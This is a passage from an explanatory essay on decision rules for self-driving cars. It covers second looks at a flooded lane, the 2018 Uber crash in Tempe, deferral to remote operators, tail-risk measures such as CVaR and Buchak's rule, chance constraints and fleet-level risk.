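| 0.475% | Slow or stop | 20 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| 1% | Stop | 20 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| 10% | Stop | 20 | 2 | 18.0 |
| 90% | Stop | 20 | 18 | 2.0 |

A second look is most valuable at a probability of 0.475 per cent, where slowing and stopping have the same expected loss. A designer who triggered second looks near 50 per cent, where the classifier's label is least certain, would be using them at the wrong probabilities. No look can reduce the expected loss by more than 20, because the car can always stop and limit its loss to 20.

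In practice, a second look can be wrong. Suppose it misses 5 per cent of floods and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of passable lanes, and that its errors are independent of the first look's. If the probability of a flood is 1 per cent beforehand, a result of "flooded" raises it to 16 per cent, and the car stops. A result of "clear" lowers it to 0.053 per cent, which is still too high to continue at full speed, so the car slows. The expected loss under this plan is about 4.1, so the imperfect look reduces it by 15.9.

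If the second look missed half of all floods instead, it would be worth nothing, because the car should stop whatever the look showed. Even a result of "clear" would leave the chance of an impassable lane at 0.53 per cent, which is above the 0.475 per cent threshold for stopping. A second look that agrees with the first also adds little evidence if it shares the first look's weaknesses, for example because it uses the same camera with the same raindrop on the lens.

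Time is the other limit. At 20 m/s, a car travels 10 metres in half a second. Assuming dry-road grip, which is generous, a car 30 metres from the water could stop with 5 metres to spare if it braked immediately. If it spends half a second looking first, it enters the water at about 32 km/h.

The car can recover some of that distance by braking gently while it looks. If it slows at 3 metres per second squared during half a second of looking and then brakes to a stop, it travels about 31 metres, compared with 35 metres if it holds its speed while looking. Brief, gentle braking does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so slowing while looking is often better than doing either alone.

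### When more computing makes the decision worse

A second look can also do harm if the car uses it badly. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) used recorded drives to measure how often this happens. They ran the same object detector on each camera image twice, once at low resolution and once at a higher resolution that takes more computing. They passed each result to the same driving software and compared the losses.

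One version of that software was a simple braking rule. It placed the detected objects on the road, picked out those in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and chose whether to keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. The loss penalised insufficient braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command.

The better detector changed the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 images from the nuScenes dataset. Across several datasets and kinds of driving software, 34 to 62 per cent of the changes made the outcome worse. In one image, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the lower-resolution one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software estimated its position incorrectly and braked hard.

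Cong and Luong explain why this doesn't contradict decision theory, in which free information can't raise the expected loss for an agent that uses it well. Their system replaced the low-resolution result with the new one, whereas an ideal agent would combine the two. Its driving rules were also fixed, and Cong and Luong counted harm in individual images, where even a good source of information can mislead.

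On all 850 nuScenes scenes, using the better detector on every image didn't reliably reduce the braking loss. Using it only on the right images, at most one in five, would have reduced the loss by 31 per cent. No car could achieve that figure, because it relies on knowing afterwards which second looks had helped. Software that learned to choose the images in advance achieved part of the reduction, though most versions lost their advantage once Cong and Luong counted the software's own computing time. The losses also leave out the distance a car covers while it computes, so the true value of a second look in traffic is probably lower.

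### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software in control and an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the car's own data:

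| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
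| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | The delay ends and an alert sounds |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. A car should also avoid hitting vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects, so the wrong labels caused harm indirectly. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It also assigned no direction of travel to unknown objects, and its predictions didn't allow for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

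The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

The delay in effect gave the software another look, but during it the software neither braked for the hazard nor alerted the operator. In that one second, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres left before impact. When the delay ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision altogether. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

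A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, rather than losing a second, it would have hit at about 31 mph. This assumes the software's limits at the time, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber later quadrupled the permitted rate of increase, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

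These reductions are valuable even though the car would still have hit her. The victim was 49. By the injury formula that Gamerdinger and colleagues use, a pedestrian of that age has about a 31 per cent chance of dying if hit at 39 mph, 7 per cent at 31 mph and 2 per cent at 22 mph. A rule that the car should brake only when it can prevent the collision treats all of these outcomes as equally bad.

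The software lost more time before the emergency than during it. According to the NTSB, the car would have stopped short of her if it had braked fully within 3.5 seconds of first detecting her, but the software didn't recognise any danger until about a second after that window closed. Braking gently for an object it couldn't identify or follow would have delayed the car by a few seconds, on a nearly empty schedule of test drives, and given the software more time to find out what the object was.

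Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In the 17 runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

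The operator was the main safeguard, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

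By the time of the November 2019 report, Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, two people rode in each car, and a camera checked whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road.

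In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after it removed the delay. That is encouraging, but at the time of the report Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. False alarms could be more frequent and more dangerous on faster, busier roads.

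### The price of caution

Uber's worry about needless braking was reasonable, because a driver close behind may be unable to react in time. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 38 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead and the second driver still brakes at 7, the second car has enough room to stop.

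The official figures are consistent with this, but they don't confirm it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and 25 were rear-end collisions. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed sudden braking, and drivers also rear-end cars stopped at traffic lights.

Even a substantial risk of a rear-end collision would not easily justify the delay in Tempe. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $1,000, mostly because of that risk. At $13 million per death, cutting the chance of death from 31 to 7 per cent is worth about $3.1 million. Braking at once is then better if the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 1 in 3,100. Waiting would make sense only if the software raised more than 3,000 false alarms for each genuine one, and such a system would need better detection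 before it went on a public road.

The harm from a needless stop also varies from moment to moment. When nobody is behind, hard braking mostly inconveniences the passengers. A car with rear-facing sensors can check for this and enter a lower severity in its table, which lowers its threshold for braking, whereas a fixed one-second delay doesn't change with the traffic.

Stopping in the wrong place can cause problems too. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, one Waymo held up traffic at Oak and Cole, a flooded junction in San Francisco, and a second became disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. The Machine Record is a public register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet.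 It paused the service at around 11 a.m., and the suspension was still in place at 3 p.m.

The Machine Record doesn't explain why either car stopped. The software may have stopped them as a precaution, or the water may have damaged them. Either way, a car stopped in a junction obstructs other road users and might hold up an ambulance.

The figure of 20 for stopping therefore assumes that the car has somewhere sensible to stop. If the figure for stopping in a junction is 100, the probability above which the car should stop instead of slowing rises from 0.475 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. This is a reason to make the decision before reaching the junction, while stopping still does little harm, not a reason to drive into a flood that has a 2 per cent chance of being there.

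A storm can also make each stop more harmful, because many cars may stop at once. One stationary robotaxi is a nuisance, but 50 running the same software in the same neighbourhood may bring traffic to a standstill. Software that evaluates each car's stop in isolation will underestimate the harm. Keeping the cars off the road during the storm avoids this but means cancelling many trips.

### Asking a human

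When the software is in doubt, it can hand the decision to a person, which is called *deferral*. People take time to respond and make mistakes, so the table has to include both the delay and the mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) defines the cost of deferring a case as the cost of the review plus the person's error rate times the cost of the error.

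Suppose a remote operator can look at the flooded lane through the car's cameras. Asking costs 5, for the operator's time and the delay, and the operator is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each state. If the lane is passable, a wrong answer causes a needless stop that costs 20. If it is impassable, a correct answer still leads to a stop at 20, and a wrong one sends the car into the water at 10,000. With p for the probability of an impassable lane, the expected cost of asking is

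5 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 20 + p × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 10,000)

which comes to 6 + 518p. At 1 per cent this is 11.2, so asking is better than stopping. The range in which asking is the best action depends strongly on how reliable the operator is:

| Operator's error rate | Ask when the chance of an impassable lane is | Expected cost of asking at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11–12.4% | 6.4 |
| 5% | 0.14–2.7% | 11.2 |
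| 10% | 0.20–1.3% | 17.2 |
| 20% | 0.40–0.55% | 29.1 |

Below each range the car should slow or continue. Above it the car should stop without asking, because stopping does little harm compared with driving into the flood, and an operator's mistake could send the car into the water. Above an error rate of about 22 per cent, asking is never the best action.

Which kind of error the operator makes matters more than how many. At a 1 per cent chance of a flood, an operator who misses 1 per cent of floods but stops the car needlessly at 20 per cent of passable lanes has an expected cost of 10.2. The operator who is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a higher expected cost, 11.2, although the first operator makes about four times as many errors.

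The penalty of 5 for asking the operator also assumes that the car has time to wait. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 200 metres in that time. The car would have to detect the water from well over 200 metres away or stop before asking. If it stops first, it has already incurred the penalty of 20, and the operator can only help it decide when to move again. Deferral therefore suits slow decisions, such as whether a stationary car can safely turn round, better than emergencies.

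In Tempe the person was already in the car, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A car that hands over control also needs to check whether the human is ready to take it. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a camera, heart rate and skin conductance to recognise when the driving situation demands a lot of the driver. A second component estimates how likely the monitor's answer is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, the system can withhold the answer and trigger a safety intervention.

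Qiu and colleagues chose the cut-off with a formula, similar to a cost table, that rewards correct answers and has separate penalties for missing a driver under high demand, for other errors, for abstaining and for delay. Unsafe misses fell to about 5 per cent, from 17.37 per cent when the system accepted every answer. The system still hadn't recognised the drivers in the cases it handed over, so the number of interventions they didn't need also counts against it. Cut-offs that worked on the calibration data also drifted for the groups on which the monitor did worst.

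### How much deferral saves

Singh and colleagues tested deferral on 15 public collections of records, including loan defaults, card fraud, medical cases and truck failures. None involved driving. They combined seven kinds of classifier with three calibration settings and ran each combination ten times on each collection, for 3,150 runs. They set the penalty at 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

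The method uses conformal prediction, with a separate 10 per cent limit on how often it may wrongly rule out each class. If exactly one label remains, the software acts on it, and if both or neither remain, it refers the case to a person. Separate limits were essential for rare hazards. With a single limit for all cases, the software kept the correct label in only 30.5 per cent of cases from the rarer class, because it could meet its target by being right about the common one. With separate limits, it kept the correct label in 92.2 per cent of them.

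With a review cost of 0.5 and a reviewer who is always right, they report the following average costs per case:

| Way of deciding | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Most probable label | 0.682 |
| Threshold based on the two error costs | 0.510 |
| Threshold replaced by deferral of doubtful cases | 0.313 |

On these figures, deferral costs 39 per cent less than a well-chosen threshold. But a summary table in the same paper gives costs of 0.340 for the threshold and 0.021 for deferral, with 71.9 per cent of cases going to a person. The 0.021 apparently leaves out the cost of the reviews. At 0.5 each, they would add 0.36 and bring deferral to about 0.38, which is worse than the threshold. The size of the saving therefore depends on which set of figures is right.

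They also report that deferral remains worthwhile up to a review cost of 0.82 when a miss costs 5, and up to 4.35 when a miss costs 50. The second figure is hard to accept as it stands. A false alarm costs 1, so treating the case as a hazard costs at most 1, and a review costing 4.35 can't be worthwhile. They compared deferral with a threshold applied to probabilities that may have been poor, and always responding would have been a lower-cost alternative.

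The savings also depend on the reviewer's accuracy. Singh and colleagues find that the savings disappear if the reviewer is wrong in 18 per cent of cases or more, and warn that tired reviewers with a heavy workload make more mistakes. Long stretches with nothing to do can be just as harmful, as when the Tempe operator's attention wandered.

They also point out that reviewers can run out of time. The queue stays finite only if

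(cases per hour × share deferred) / (number of people × cases each can handle per hour) < 1

Suppose each remote operator can handle 30 requests an hour. On a dry day with 3 requests an hour, one operator is enough. If a storm produces 300 requests an hour about doubtful puddles, even ten operators working nonstop could not keep up, because requests arrive unevenly and a backlog would grow. The cars would then wait longer for answers just when they need help most. Designers can have the cars defer fewer cases as the queue grows, but the cars must then have a safe action to take without an answer.

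### Separate limits on misses and false alarms

A designer can set a maximum rate for each kind of error, instead of assigning each error a weight, and have the software abstain as rarely as those limits allow. Kalan and colleagues study this approach. The software learns two rules, one that accepts cases as possibly hazardous and one that accepts them as possibly harmless. It answers when only one rule accepts the case and abstains when both do.

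For example, a designer might require the car to miss at most 1 per cent of impassable lanes and raise false alarms on at most 5 per cent of passable ones. A weak classifier can't meet both limits if it has to answer every time. It can meet them by abstaining on uncertain cases, although it may have to abstain very often.

Kalan and colleagues prove how quickly software can learn such rules from data. The share of unnecessary abstentions falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. In tests on artificial and real data, their method did better than an earlier one that first estimates the class probabilities.

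The error limits hold only approximately, within a margin that depends on the number of examples of each class in the data. In the earlier set of 100,000 road segments, with 100 floods, the margin would be roughly 30 times as wide for misses as for false alarms, even though the limit on misses matters most for safety.

Demanding exact limits can also backfire. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which a fixed rule never needs to abstain if its errors may equal the limits, but must always abstain if its errors have to stay strictly below them. Letting the software choose at random between a learned rule and one that accepts everything solves this problem on average. A passenger might reasonably object to a car that chooses at random how to handle a flood, even if the average is correct.

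With separate limits, the designer doesn't have to state how much worse a drowning is than a delay, but the limits still imply a ratio. If the software's probabilities are accurate and the limits lead it to abstain when the probability that a lane is impassable is between 0.1 and 90 per cent, it behaves as though a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The limits also don't depend on how common the hazard is. If the share of impassable lanes rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a 1 per cent limit on misses allows ten times as many cars into the water.

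## Rare catastrophes: expected cost against limits on risk

A designer who caps the rate of misses is departing from the rule of lowest expected cost. Under that rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. Many people think this gives too little weight to the rare loss when it could be a drowning. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that her car does not crash on average.

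Several other rules give disasters more weight. They use the same probabilities and costs, but combine them differently.

### Four rules at the flooded lane

In the flooded-lane table, continuing has a cost of 0 if the lane is passable and 10,000 if it is impassable. Slowing has a cost of 1 or 4,000, and stopping has a cost of 20 either way. At a 0.1 per cent chance that the lane is impassable, the expected cost is 10 for continuing, 5 for slowing and 20 for stopping, so the car should slow.

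The *worst-case rule* compares only the largest cost that each action could have:

worst case of a = max C(a, s), over all states s with P(s) > 0

The worst cases are 10,000, 4,000 and 20, so the car stops, and it would still stop if the chance of a flood were one in a trillion. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

The *tail average*, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), lies between these two rules. The designer chooses a share α of the worst outcomes, such as 1 per cent, and averages the costs within it:

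tail average of a = (1/α) × Σ w(s) × C(a, s), summed over all states s

Here w(s) is the part of P(s) that falls within the worst share. If the car slows, floods make up a tenth of the worst 1 per cent and ordinary crossings make up the rest. The tail average is (0.001 × 4,000 + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01, or about 401. It is 1,000 for continuing and 20 for stopping, so the car should stop.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from an action's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. With the utilities u₁ to uₙ in order from worst to best, the formula is:

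value of a = u₁ + Σ r(probability of at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n

The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, and the agent is cautious. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, compares a dull, stable job worth 4 with a risky start-up that has an expected utility of 4.01. With squared probabilities, the start-up is worth only 3.10, so a cautious person takes the stable job.

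If the car slows at the flooded lane, the worst outcome is −4,000, and there is a 99.9 per cent chance of doing better by 3,999. The value of slowing is −4,000 + 0.999² × 3,999, or a cost of about 9. Squaring the probability gives the average cost if the car faced the lane twice, independently, and only the worse result counted.

| Rule | Continue | Slow | Stop | Best action | Stop if the chance of a flood exceeds |
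|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 5 | 20 | Slow | 0.475% |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 20 | 9 | 20 | Slow | 0.24% |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 1,000 | 401 | 20 | Stop | 0.00475% |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 4,000 | 20 | Stop | 0% |

### How much caution each rule adds

When a flood is less likely than α, the tail average leads to the same choice as expected cost with the flood's probability divided by α. Averaging over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes therefore multiplies that probability by 100, and the car stops if the chance of a flood is above about 1 in 21,000. Averaging over the worst 10 per cent raises the threshold to about 1 in 2,100, and averaging over all outcomes is the same as using expected cost.

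Squaring the probabilities roughly doubles the weight of a rare flood, while raising them to the power of 100 would give almost the same threshold as the 1 per cent tail average. The choice of exponent or tail percentage therefore matters more than the choice between the two rules, and neither rule has an obviously right setting.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) treats an agent's attitude to risk as a third element alongside its probabilities and utilities. A cautious agent in her theory isn't pessimistic, since its beliefs don't depend on how bad the outcomes are. She therefore rejects the reading that both rules make the mistake they resemble, which is raising the probability of a flood because a flood would be terrible. In software, if a car stores its unadjusted estimate of 0.1 per cent and adds the extra weight only when it chooses an action, developers can still check its probabilities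 for calibration.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to minimise the tail average in finance. It is equal to the smallest value, over all cut-offs t, of

t + (average cost in excess of t) / α

For slowing, the best cut-off is 1. The average excess is 0.001 × 3,999, and the result is again 401. Software can search for the best action and cut-off together, which helps when a car has thousands of possible paths instead of three actions.

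A tail average is easy to miscalculate from a small table. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, gives an example with an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing, 15 per cent of losing 10 and 5 per cent of losing 50. The worst tenth consists of the whole 5 per cent at 50 and only a third of the 15 per cent at 10, so its average is 30. Averaging every loss of 10 or more gives 20 instead. The error would be far larger at the flooded lane, where the cut-off for slowing is 1 and every outcome of slowing has a cost of at least 1, so this shortcut would return the ordinary expected cost of 5 instead of 401. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete losses like these.

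### Choosing a sensible measure of risk

Some common measures of risk lead to plainly bad choices. One adds the variance of the costs to their average, to penalise unpredictable results. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more, so it scores 3.75 against 3.44 and the robot picks the second for its lower score.

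*Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest cost that an action exceeds with a probability of at most α. If α is 1 per cent and the chance of a flood is 0.1 per cent, the VaR is 0 for continuing, 1 for slowing and 20 for stopping. A car that minimised VaR would continue at full speed, however costly the flood, because the flood's probability is below α. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with the tail average for measuring market risk.

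Majumdar and Pavone propose six requirements for a robot's measure of risk. For example, one action must not count as less risky than another if its cost is at least as high in every state, and the risk of running two robots together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Expected cost, the worst case and the tail average all meet these requirements, so the requirements rule out some bad measures but don't settle how cautious a car should be.

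### Limits on the probability of harm

A designer can also set a hard limit on the probability of a serious loss, known as a *chance constraint*:

P(cost of a > c) ≤ ε

The car then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the limit. Suppose the chance of driving into deep water must not exceed 0.05 per cent, and a car that slows still drives into an impassable lane four times in ten. The car may continue if the chance that the lane is impassable is at most 0.05 per cent, and may slow if it is at most 0.125 per cent. Above 0.125 per cent it must stop, although slowing would have a lower expected cost than stopping up to 0.475 per cent.

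The limit is easy to explain to a regulator, and it suits events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. But Majumdar and Pavone point out that it doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds c. An empty car stuck in a flooded street and a full one swept into a creek would count the same. The limit can also rule out every action. If the car detects the water too late, every option may carry more than a 0.05 per cent chance of driving into it, and the designer needs another rule to choose among them.

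A limit on the risk of each decision doesn't limit a fleet's total risk. If one in 10,000 of Waymo's half a million weekly trips reaches a lane that may be flooded, the fleet meets 50 such lanes a week, or 2,600 a year. If each lane has a 0.1 per cent chance of being impassable, a limit of 0.1 per cent per decision would let the cars continue at all of them, though on average about 2.6 would be impassable. If the lanes are independent, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one car drives into a flood during the year.

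To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the limit for each decision would have to be about 0.002 per cent, and if the fleet doubled, the limit would have to be halved. This may seem odd, since adding cars elsewhere does not make a passenger worse off. A limit per million trips would stay the same as the fleet grew, but it would let the total number of victims grow with the company.

A designer with a yearly limit on floods also has to divide it among the lanes. Giving every lane the same limit is wasteful, because some stops prevent more harm than others. If the fleet meets many lanes, the designer can stay within the total at the lowest expected cost by adding the same surcharge to the cost of driving into deep water at every lane, and raising it until the expected number of floods is low enough. This turns the yearly limit into a higher figure for deep water in an ordinary cost table.

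### The repetition argument

The size of a fleet also provides an argument for using expected cost. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a car coming from behind crashes into it, killing the two people in that car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks many people would still stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

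She then considers an engineer who has to settle 100,000 such choices at once. If the choices are independent, staying in the lane causes 300 deaths on average. Changing lanes causes 200 on average, with about a 0.7 per cent chance of more than 250. From the engineer's perspective, the cautious choice of staying in the lane almost certainly kills more people.

The same argument applies to the 2,600 doubtful lanes. Stopping at all of them costs 52,000 a year. Slowing at all of them costs about 2,600 a year, plus 10,000 for each car that drives into a flood, which happens about once a year on average. Slowing costs more than stopping only if five or more cars drive into floods in the same year, which has about a 0.4 per cent chance.

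Rules that are more cautious than expected cost also become less cautious when applied to a whole year. Under the tail average, stopping was better for a single lane with a 0.1 per cent chance of a flood. But in the worst 1 per cent of years, slowing at every lane costs about 48,000 on average and stopping costs 52,000, so slowing is better under the same rule with the same 1 per cent when it is applied to the whole year. With Buchak's squared probabilities, the threshold for stopping rises from 0.24 per cent for a single lane to about 0.37 per cent for a policy covering the year's 2,600 lanes, which is closer to the 0.475 per cent for expected cost.

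Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, accepts that repeating a gamble reduces its risk. Two people with different attitudes to risk may disagree about whether to take a certain $4 or a single coin flip that pays $10 or nothing. They will usually agree about a long series of flips, which is nearly certain to average about $5 per flip. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if people judge whole courses of action, Buchak's theory gives approximately the same advice as expected utility, so it isn't a true alternative.

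Thoma leaves open whether a fleet must use expected cost. She asks on whose behalf a car makes its decisions. If it acts for its user, it should arguably share the user's attitude to risk, and perhaps offer a setting for it. If it acts for the designer or regulator, the total across the fleet matters most. Cautious cars would almost certainly cause more deaths overall, but risk-neutral cars would make choices that some of their users would never have endorsed.

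The second view seems more convincing for floods. A company writes one policy for thousands of cars and can foresee the yearly total, which no individual driver can do.

### When the floods come together

The repetition argument relies on the lanes being independent, which they might not be in a storm or after a software fault. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100, none of the 2,600 doubtful lanes is impassable, but in the remaining year, 10 per cent of them are. The average chance that a lane is impassable is still 0.1 per cent, but in the bad year, slowing at every lane would send about 104 cars into deep water.

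| Cost over a year | Slow, floods independent | Slow, floods in one bad year | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13,000 | 13,000 | 52,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 48,000 | 1,040,000 | 52,000 |

The expected cost is the same in both cases, but the tail average over the year now strongly favours stopping. This agrees with another of Majumdar and Pavone's requirements. If two costs always rise and fall together, neither offsets the other, so their combined risk is the sum of their separate risks.

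Someone who minimises expected cost would still choose to slow, and could reply that 104 wrecked cars in one year are no worse than one a year for 104 years, which is true only if the costs simply add up. Losing 104 cars in one storm could overwhelm rescue services or bankrupt the operator, in which case each additional flooded car does more harm than the last. The cost table should include this extra harm. Minimising expected cost will then also lead to more caution during a storm, without a new decision rule.

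The example also assumes that nobody reacts. An operator would presumably notice after the first few floods and suspend the service, as Waymo did in San Antonio. That could prevent most of the 104 losses at a far lower cost than stopping at every puddle in ordinary years.

### Plans that change on arrival

Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also recommend a plan and then recommend abandoning it. Suppose a car leaves the depot with a 10 per cent chance of meeting a doubtful lane, and the lane, if the car meets it, has a 0.3 per cent chance of being impassable. If it doesn't meet one, there is no cost. Its designer uses Buchak's rule with squared probabilities:

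| When the car compares the actions | Slow | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the depot | 2.6 | 3.8 | Slow |
| At the lane | 25 | 20 | Stop |

The car has learned only that it will face the lane, and its plan already covered that case. If the car ranked its options by expected cost, the figures at the depot would be exactly a tenth of those at the lane, so the ranking could not change.

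This conflicts with the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two plans have the same result whenever some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on what happens otherwise. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) explains how a bookmaker could exploit an agent that violates this principle by letting it choose a plan and then charging it to switch. Buchak replies that a rational agent either takes its own later choices into account when it plans, or commits to a plan. Briggs notes that the first approach can lead an agent to accept a loss to avoid information, which would be worrying in a car that can take a second look at the water.

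Software can commit to a plan more easily than a person can, because engineers can fix the policy before the car sets out. But they then have to choose the point at which to evaluate the policy, and that choice affects the threshold.

Tail averages have a similar problem. Majumdar and Pavone give an example of a plan that exceeds the risk limit today, even though it will be acceptable tomorrow whatever happens in between. They propose measuring risk one step at a time, working back from the end. This makes the judgements consistent, but they concede that the resulting number is hard to interpret.

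### When nobody knows the probability

The case for extra caution seems stronger when the probabilities themselves are doubtful. A car may have little evidence about a type of road that its software has rarely seen, and the developer may be able to say only that the chance of an impassable lane is between 0.05 and 0.6 per cent. One response is to use the highest expected cost that fits this range:

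cautious cost of a = max Σ P(s) × C(a, s), over all plausible probabilities P

Using the cautious figure of 0.6 per cent, slowing has a cost of 25 and stopping has a cost of 20, so the car stops. At the middle of the range, 0.325 per cent, slowing would have a cost of only 14.

Majumdar and Pavone show that tail averages are a special case of this rule. The average cost of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes equals the highest expected cost possible if any outcome could be up to 100 times as likely as estimated. A developer who suspects that the software understates the probability of floods by a factor of ten could therefore average the worst 10 per cent, which is easier to justify than a setting based on a general dislike of risk.

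A defender of expected cost would reply that the probability should take account of any doubts about it. If 0.05 and 0.6 per cent are equally plausible, the chance of a flood is 0.325 per cent, and the car should slow. This is persuasive for a single lane, since only the average affects the expected cost. But a developer who can't say how plausible each value is has no average to calculate. The ends of the range are then guesses too, though, and a developer can make the car as cautious as they like by raising the upper end.

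The same uncertainty also affects every vehicle in the fleet. If the software's estimate is too low on one unfamiliar road, it is probably too low on similar roads, so averaging over many trips offers little protection against this error. Testing and depth gauges would help more than a permanently cautious rule because they could correct the estimate.

### What the person at risk is owed

A robotaxi company can average its fleet's losses over a year, but a passenger who drowns has no later trips to offset her loss. Buchak similarly notes that a person choosing a career has only one life in which to succeed or fail. She accepts a wide range of attitudes to such risks as reasonable, but she argues that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude is unknown must give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person might. A robotaxi company rarely knows its passengers' attitudes to risk and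 knows nothing about a pedestrian's.

Designers can include the permanence of death in the severity they assign to a death, so permanence alone isn't a reason to abandon expected cost. Buchak's argument instead concerns how much weight to give a bad outcome once everyone agrees how bad it is.

Expected cost also does not reflect how risk is distributed. Thoma gives the example of an unavoidable harm that will fall on one of two people. Tossing a coin seems fairer than picking a victim, but both have the same expected cost. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a talk that taking risks for another person is closely connected to dividing benefits and burdens among people. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern to people who depend on others' decisions about an AI system and can be wronged if those decision-makers neglect their responsibilities. Suppose a fleet's cars keep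 driving through a street that floods often, to save passengers a detour. The street's residents would have a complaint of this kind even if the fleet's total cost were as low as possible.

But fairness to the person exposed doesn't always favour the choice that looks cautious. In Thoma's lane-change example, the pedestrian has a 0.3 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, while each person in the other car has a 0.1 per cent chance if it changes lanes. Changing lanes therefore lowers both the highest risk to any individual and the expected number of deaths. The only advantage of staying is that it avoids the outcome in which two people die together, and it isn't clear why the pedestrian should bear a higher risk for that.

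### Where extra caution moves the risk

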